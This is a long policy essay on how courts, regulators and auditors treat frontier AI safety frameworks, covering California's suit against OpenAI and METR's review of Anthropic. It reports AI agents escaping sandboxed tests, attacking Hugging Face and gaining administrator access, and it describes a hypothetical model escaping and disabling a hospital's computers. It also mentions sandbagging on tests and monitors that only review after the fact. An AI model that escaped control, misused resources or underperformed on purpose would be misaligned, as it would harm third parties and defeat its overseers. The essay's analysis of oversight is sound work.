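A company may not need a safe harbor if judges are easily impressed by its procedures. The best evidence comes from employment law, where the sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but included little guidance on how to comply, and employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. In a 1999 study, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel professionals had promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts gave them much support. Judges later came to accept the idea. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably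 failed to use their procedures.

Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues measured the trend in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a sample of more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether a judge mentioned an employer's internal procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, which meant accepting their existence as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. Deference became more common over time, and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

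The study cannot show how often that deference led to the wrong result, since some of the procedures may have worked well. It also covers only disputes that produced a written opinion, while most lawsuits settle or end earlier. But an earlier study gives reason to doubt that judges can tell whether a procedure works just from the fact that it exists. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management. Making particular people or committees responsible for the result did much more.

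In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec extended the criticism to corporate compliance in general. American law often reduces a company's punishment if it had an "effective" compliance program, but leaves companies and the professionals who sell compliance services to define "effective". Courts and prosecutors struggle to tell a serious program from an imitation, so a company can get much of the legal benefit from an imitation, which is cheaper. Krawiec reviewed studies of ethics codes and similar programs and found little evidence that they reduced misconduct. She warned that the result is too little deterrence and heavy spending on programs that do not work.

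Her evidence also has limits. Many of the studies she reviewed compared companies that had a code with companies that did not, so they are weak evidence about the best programs. Companies with more misconduct may also be more likely to adopt a code, which would make codes look useless even if they helped.

Research on pollution avoids some of these problems because regulators measure emissions and inspect factories. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, and found that its members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the program had no real penalties for members that ignored it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) found more hopeful results among factories that had promised the US government to police themselves under the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely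 to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor record to begin with. A voluntary promise can therefore change behaviour, but its effect seems to depend partly on outside surveillance.

No court decision published by early December 2026 appears to have accepted or rejected a frontier framework as a defence. California's suit against OpenAI is only weeks old, and the families who have sued AI companies over their children's suicides may get rulings sooner. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told the Illinois hearing in April that there were at least seven such families. However, their cases concern a kind of harm that most frontier frameworks don't cover.

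Edelman's findings suggest opposite predictions about whether a judge would defer to the company in the first case about a framework. Judges in employment cases deferred most when the matter in dispute was hard to observe, and it is hard for a judge to observe whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. But the victims of a disaster that killed a hundred people would have far more clout than a single employee, which might make deference less likely. They could hire experts to examine the company's tests, and a state might sue alongside them.

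## Safety documents as evidence against the company

A safety framework can make a company look careful, but regulators and plaintiffs can also quote it against the company. Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, writes in its framework, "We monitor every test of a dangerous model around the clock." One night nobody is watching, and Heron escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers. A consumer protection agency could call the sentence a false statement to customers. The hospital could cite it as proof that the company knew such tests were dangerous, and as a standard of care the company set for itself and failed to meet. Investors who had bought the company's shares could claim that the sentence hid a risk.

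None of these arguments requires an AI law. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for messages connected with its antidepressant Prozac. The Federal Trade Commission accused Lilly of deception because the company had voluntarily promised in its privacy policy to protect such information, but had not properly trained or supervised the employee who sent the email. Lilly settled in 2002.

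Breaking a safety commitment generally does not by itself prove negligence. American courts often let a jury see a company's internal rules as evidence of the care the company thought necessary, but they generally do not treat those rules as the legal standard. If they did, a company that set stricter rules than its competitors would be easier to sue than one that promised nothing.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

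Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, used several of these arguments when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Al Jazeera's *California files lawsuit against OpenAI alleging lack of proper safeguards* (2026) described the suit as the first by a state over the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has yet to prove them. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

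The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money by believing the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent a breakout, and implied that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

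The state calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it uses in its public products when training and experimenting with its models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", including its Preparedness Framework. The state accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

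OpenAI could argue, much as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that the framework did not require such monitoring for a hacking test run by researchers. But under the Unfair Competition Law, it also matters how an ordinary reader would understand OpenAI's assurances. A reader told that OpenAI monitored its models would be unlikely to guess that some of the most dangerous tests were an exception. Loose wording may therefore protect a company from the charge that it broke its framework, but not from the charge that it misled people about its safety.

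A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's own publications may help the state show similar knowledge. The complaint points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for "nearly a decade", and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

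The state may find it harder to show that enough people suffered. Hugging Face is one company, so the state stresses the risk to everyone else, arguing in its complaint that a future loss of control could affect any service that depends on a computer system or the internet. A court would have to decide whether that danger is serious and immediate enough to count as a nuisance.

The more openly OpenAI described a danger, the stronger the nuisance claim and the weaker the deception claim, because it is easier to prove that the company knew of the danger but harder to argue that the company hid it. Five months before the attack, OpenAI conceded in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that its internal monitors reviewed the model's actions only after the model had taken them. That admission is good evidence both that OpenAI knew of a weakness and that it disclosed one. Bonta could answer that few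 customers read system cards, while the reassuring statements reached many more people.

### Allegations, evidence and remedies

Parts of the state's account match what OpenAI or reporters had already made public. Other parts rest on the complaint alone.

| Subject | What the state alleges | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | About 700 agents took part and made roughly 17,600 hostile moves in two and a half days | OpenAI disclosed the attack in July |
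| Discovery | OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, but the news site CalMatters wrote that OpenAI discovered the attack while evaluating its models |
| Earlier warnings | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks | None yet made public in court |
| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests | OpenAI has disclosed some incidents, including one in September |
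| Cooperation | OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages | OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the state |

The 80 incidents probably vary widely in seriousness. The worst that the complaint describes include attacks on foreign government databases of health information and an incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The state says it cannot assess the rest because OpenAI has refused to describe all the incidents it knows about.

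OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI also says it has published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

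The weakness may well be common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be careless, as in the case of the tug owner without radios. Showing that the practice is common also does not answer the charge of deception, because other companies’ practices have little bearing on whether OpenAI described its own tests accurately.

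The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. It does not seek damages on behalf of Hugging Face. The total would depend on what a court counts as a violation. At $5,000 per violation for the two defendants combined, the penalties would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $88 million if it counted 17,600 hostile moves. A court could also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

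The state also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up money it gained through unlawful practices, and for court orders to end the nuisance and change how the company operates. These orders could constrain OpenAI more than the penalties. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test or cut its training systems off from the internet, OpenAI could no longer relax those safeguards by amending a document, and it could be held in contempt of court for ignoring the order.

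OpenAI may respond that no order is necessary. It said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*), but another model escaped in September, after the first round of improvements.

The case has barely begun. Reuters' *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter, the latest development it covers. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI did not have to answer in court before mid-December.

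### Other suits that use safety statements

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts "while falsely assuring users it was safe". These theories may not survive in court, partly because product liability law developed around physical goods, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* pointed out.

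Florida also uses a precise promise against OpenAI. According to Tokenfeed, a technology news site, the state alleges that the company devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of a promised 20%. This comparison may be unfair. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its computing power has grown so much since then that a small share of today's total could be enough to keep the promise. The specific figure made OpenAI easier to attack, but the promise's exact wording may also give the company a defence that a vague promise would not.

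In private suits, plaintiffs have used OpenAI's safety work mainly to show what the company knew and who was responsible. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in 2025 that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of releasing the same model knowing it was unsafe, and of failing to warn consumers. The plaintiff says he lost his career and his home after using the model.

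Watwe reported in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* that a woman known as Jane Doe sued OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its subsidiaries in April 2026. Doe says the parent is responsible for the company's risk-management framework, which supports her decision to include it in the suit. A framework can therefore help a plaintiff even if nobody broke it, because it shows who had the power to prevent the harm.

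### What a stock-market filing adds

Safety statements carry more legal weight when a company puts them in a registration statement, the document it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public (usually a Form S-1 for a first sale). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact when it took effect. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

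Investors who sue under Section 11 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually do not have to prove that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they can show that they investigated the claims with reasonable care. Investors can also bring a securities suit over a framework on a company's website, but they must generally prove intent or recklessness. When a company repeats a promise from its framework in an S-1, an honest mistake therefore becomes more expensive, and people outside the safety team have a financial reason to check the promise.

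Anthropic's S-1 shows how this pressure might work. The company first warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, then amended the filing in November to say that it had. A warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because the company had kept referring investors to old, hypothetical risk warnings after it discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic's policy lets it decide whether it has met the threshold, but securities law gave it a strong reason to tell investors promptly once it had decided.

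Anthropic based its announcement on expectations about future models. Federal law protects many forecasts by companies that are already listed, but not those made in an initial public offering. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a statement of opinion can also mislead if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Anthropic reduced this risk by explaining that it had not observed the required speed-up from current models. Without that explanation, the filing would have seemed to contradict the system card Anthropic had published the day before.

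Investors can also sue over a safety system that covers less than the company implied. BP had told investors about a new system for managing safety across its operations, but the system did not apply to rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in 2010. A federal judge in Texas allowed some claims about BP's safety statements to proceed and dismissed others. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap, because its cyber safeguards covered products better than research tests. A company selling shares would be safer describing such a gap than telling investors that it had "robust safeguards".

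### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

American courts often dismiss general claims such as "safety is our priority" as puffery, meaning they are too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A lawyer for Heron's company would therefore prefer "we are committed to responsible testing" to the sentence about monitoring every test around the clock. SB 53's requirement that a company follow its published framework creates the same incentive, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

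There is little evidence that legal risk has already made AI frameworks vaguer. A 2025 SaferAI study of twelve frameworks found that their wording was vague before SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot be the original cause. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework looks more like defensive drafting, because it promises risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and has no explicit rule for halting development. But OpenAI's voluntary framework already used phrases like "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is also weak evidence, because SB 53 did not cover the document that contained the commitment.

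Advisers sometimes tell companies to check their safety claims rather than make them vague. After California sued, the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau published a blog post telling businesses to treat their public descriptions of safeguards as claims that a regulator could test against internal records. It recommended checking those claims against the actual controls before a release. A company that found a mismatch might weaken its promise, but it might also fix the control. However, the firm sells compliance services, and one blog post is weak evidence of the advice AI companies get from their own lawyers.

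Other fields offer better evidence that liability can make companies say less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after their shareholders sued them over their disclosures. In June 2024, when Canada passed a law requiring businesses to substantiate environmental claims, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website. Some of the material may have been misleading, in which case the public was better off without it, but readers could no longer check any of it.

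Liability can also encourage disclosure. Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies often announced bad earnings news early, and argued that they did so partly to limit the cost of lawsuits for concealing it. AI companies face some of this pressure too. In its complaint, California criticises OpenAI for what it withheld as well as for what it said, and a coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded more information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

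Companies looking less closely for risks may be a greater danger than vague promises. Vague wording does not protect a company if its test logs prove that it foresaw an accident, so a cynical lawyer might advise companies to run fewer tests or write less down. Following that advice would also carry legal risk, because failing to test a powerful model could be negligent. But recklessness usually requires knowledge of the risk, so a company that never looked for it would be harder to convict of recklessness.

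Legislators could limit vagueness by prescribing what a framework must contain. Joel Reidenberg and colleagues (2016) compared the wording of privacy policies and found less ambiguity where financial companies followed a form designed by federal regulators. SB 53 prescribes ten topics but lets a company describe its "approach" to each in its own words. A stricter law could require the company to state, for example, which tests it monitors in real time and how quickly it can shut one down. A company could still choose weak safeguards, but readers would be able to judge them.

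Legislators could also protect candid disclosure without excusing bad conduct. SB 53 partly does this by exempting misleading statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption does not cover claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so California could bring its deception case without proving bad faith. California's rules of evidence already generally bar plaintiffs from using safeguards added after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. Without that rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to delay its new monitoring until the lawsuits ended.

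American aviation law goes further. It bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, so investigators can state the probable cause of a crash without deciding who pays. The underlying facts can still be presented in court. A similar rule for AI incidents could make it safer for a company like OpenAI to explain its 80 losses of control to a safety regulator, while still letting an injured person use the company's logs to prove what happened.

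## Outside verification of whether a framework was followed

Courts usually examine a company's safety practices after an accident. An outside reviewer can examine them earlier to assess whether the company followed its framework, whether its claims about risk are true, or whether its standard is good enough. A reassuring answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, promises to run an uplift trial before each release. Its framework counts Heron's help as "substantial" only if novices who use the model get at least ten times as many laboratory steps right as novices who have only the internet. The company runs the trial and reports that Heron doubles the novices' score. An auditor can confirm from the records that the company ran the trial on time and applied its rule correctly. A university laboratory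 can repeat the trial and confirm that the score about doubles. Neither check shows that tenfold is a sensible limit. The company could pass both even if Heron made novices nine times as successful, because its framework would still not count that help as substantial.

A clean audit may make a lax company look more careful than it is, because a lenient framework is easier to follow. Financial audits have less of this problem because accountants compare a company's books with standards the company didn't write.

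### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside work so far has examined whether companies' risk claims are true, and METR has done much of it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. All except Amazon took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and a review of one section of the company's August Risk Report.

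For the assessment, METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". The access included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and forecasts of a future model's results.

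METR's access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore checked Anthropic's interpretation of its records more than the records themselves.

METR examined whether Anthropic's models had improved faster since October 2025 than they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most of Anthropic's staff gained access to them.

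The unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models made a lasting change in that rate look more likely.

The estimate is rough. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

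Using this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that testers can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Research also involves choosing which problem to work on, and benchmarks of this kind provide little evidence about that.

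*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even when staff can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day, they may still have to wait a week for the computing power to run it.

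Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

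Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's policy as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is better than most claims of commercial secrecy, since publishing methods for faster AI research would add to the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

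### What the August Risk Report left out

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR also read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

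Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators that Anthropic tracks. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling, so readers of the public version would have concluded that the company was still short of the threshold, when the private version indicated that it might have reached it.

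This does not prove that Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic states in the policy that it intends Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", which is hard to violate, and METR agreed with the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. Cotra (2026) went further than METR's review in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding on 6 November that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold. That week, the company had told investors only that it might soon do so. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had no part in the review, and did not see the redacted evidence.

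In May, METR (2026) had judged the February Risk Report more harshly, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably. The report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

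A third, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not ask for any redactions, and METR's reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The terms of outside evaluation are changing. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-member METR team, which has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up its veto and kept only a right to redact narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it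 thinks a redaction is justified. Three weeks later, METR published its assessment, for which Anthropic still had the broader right to redact anything non-public, perhaps because that work had begun in August.

### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to complete an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has "significantly redacted" the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic places it above its threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The trust can also request a review at any time, though the result may stay private.

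When Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, it therefore also concluded that it did not have to let anyone review the report. To its credit, it invited METR to do so anyway. Anthropic must publish its next Risk Report by February 2027, and a review may be compulsory if that report covers a model that the company places above the threshold.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, in consultation with its board and with the trust's approval. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Anthropic excludes any organisation with a financial interest in the company, and any team whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, romantically involved with, or living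 with anyone at the company.

Reviewers see far more than the public does. Anthropic can redact the public version for reasons that include trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It can withhold material from reviewers only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. They are not allowed to reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

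Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then. The review can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but it will often come too late to affect the decision that the report defends.

These reviewers assess the claims in a Risk Report. Separately, about once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its policy. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its August report on schedule, collected internal feedback and informed the board, without considering whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing this review, and its detailed independence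 rules apply only to reviewers of Risk Reports.

### A government test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A government body can check a company's claim about a model by testing the model. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised the range, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

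The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-guarded company might be harder to attack. But the network was hardened, nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. This is strong evidence that OpenAI was right to give its highest rating.

The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so its tests are not evidence that OpenAI followed its framework or that its safeguards were good enough for a release. GPT-6 Astra had also been available for almost three months by then.

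It is easier to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. One successful attack proves that the model has the ability, but a failed attack may mean only that the testers used the model badly. Outside tests are therefore better at supporting a company's alarming claims about a model than its reassuring ones, although a company that wants to sell the model has more reason to exaggerate the reassuring ones.

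### Annual audits in Illinois

No American law required Anthropic or OpenAI to accept any of this scrutiny. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Auditors will be able to compare what a company did with the framework that SB 315 makes it publish. This shows whether the company kept its commitments, but it cannot make up for a framework that contains few of them. The audit clause that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have partly addressed this problem. Auditors would have reported breaches and any passages too unclear for them to tell whether the company had complied, so a framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" would have led to a bad report.

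The value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on how independent the auditors are. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and limits auditors' conflicts of interest. An auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

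How much the public learns from an audit also depends on the rules for publishing it. Under the European rules, a platform must publish its audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages if it gives regulators the full text and explains the cuts. New York City's weaker rule has required employers since 2023 to publish independent bias audits of some hiring software, but employers could largely decide for themselves whether their software fell under the law. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, though given that discretion, a missing report did not prove a violation. Illinois will have only a handful of companies to watch, so a missing audit should be easier to notice.

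### How researchers would design a review

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that a review could make a company more likely to follow its framework and give its staff, customers and regulators some assurance that it had. They acknowledge that reviews cost money, can damage a company's reputation and create another route for sensitive information to leak. For each practical choice, such as who conducts the review, what they can read and how much they publish, the paper describes a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version.

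A company could start with a minimal review and do more later, but it might advertise even the minimal review as proof of safety. The paper relies mostly on analogies with other industries because there were hardly any reviews of AI frameworks to study.

Miles Brundage, who wrote the paper with Homewood and others and previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to study and promote audits of frontier companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define an audit more broadly than a compliance review. An auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Judging them against those standards could show that a company's framework was too lenient.

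The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's assessment of Anthropic would fall well short of the top level because METR worked from records that Anthropic supplied. A scale like this would make it harder for companies to use the word "audited" for very different amounts of scrutiny. But somebody would still have to write the standards, and it is harder to agree on what counts as adequate protection than on what an auditor may read.

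### Paying auditors and finding enough of them

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

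A state could copy this design by charging AI developers a levy, choosing the auditors itself and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. The repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat, because auditors have no measurement like a smokestack reading to test a standard such as "sufficiently minimize". They would still work for plain facts, such as whether a company ran a test or monitored a training run.

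METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, only has authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has ties too close for real independence. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Gyges is right that this comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

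In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic's report had understated an acceleration that was awkward for the company, and that most of the best evidence was missing. This seems to weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Friendly reviewers might still be slow to suspect deliberate deception. Anthropic's rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates but not friends, and a stricter rule would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work.

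EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Accounting firms know how to trace whether a company followed a procedure, but few of their staff could tell whether a model had deliberately underperformed on a test. Specialist groups can test models but have less expertise in checking corporate compliance. A clause that California abandoned would have required each audit team to include experts in both corporate compliance and AI safety.

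Companies can also divide the work. Anthropic's policy lets it send different sections of a report to different reviewers, and the company already works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Governments can train more evaluators in bodies like the UK institute. Until there are more evaluators, strict limits on how long one auditor may serve the same company could leave that company with nobody competent to hire.

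### Secrets and late tests

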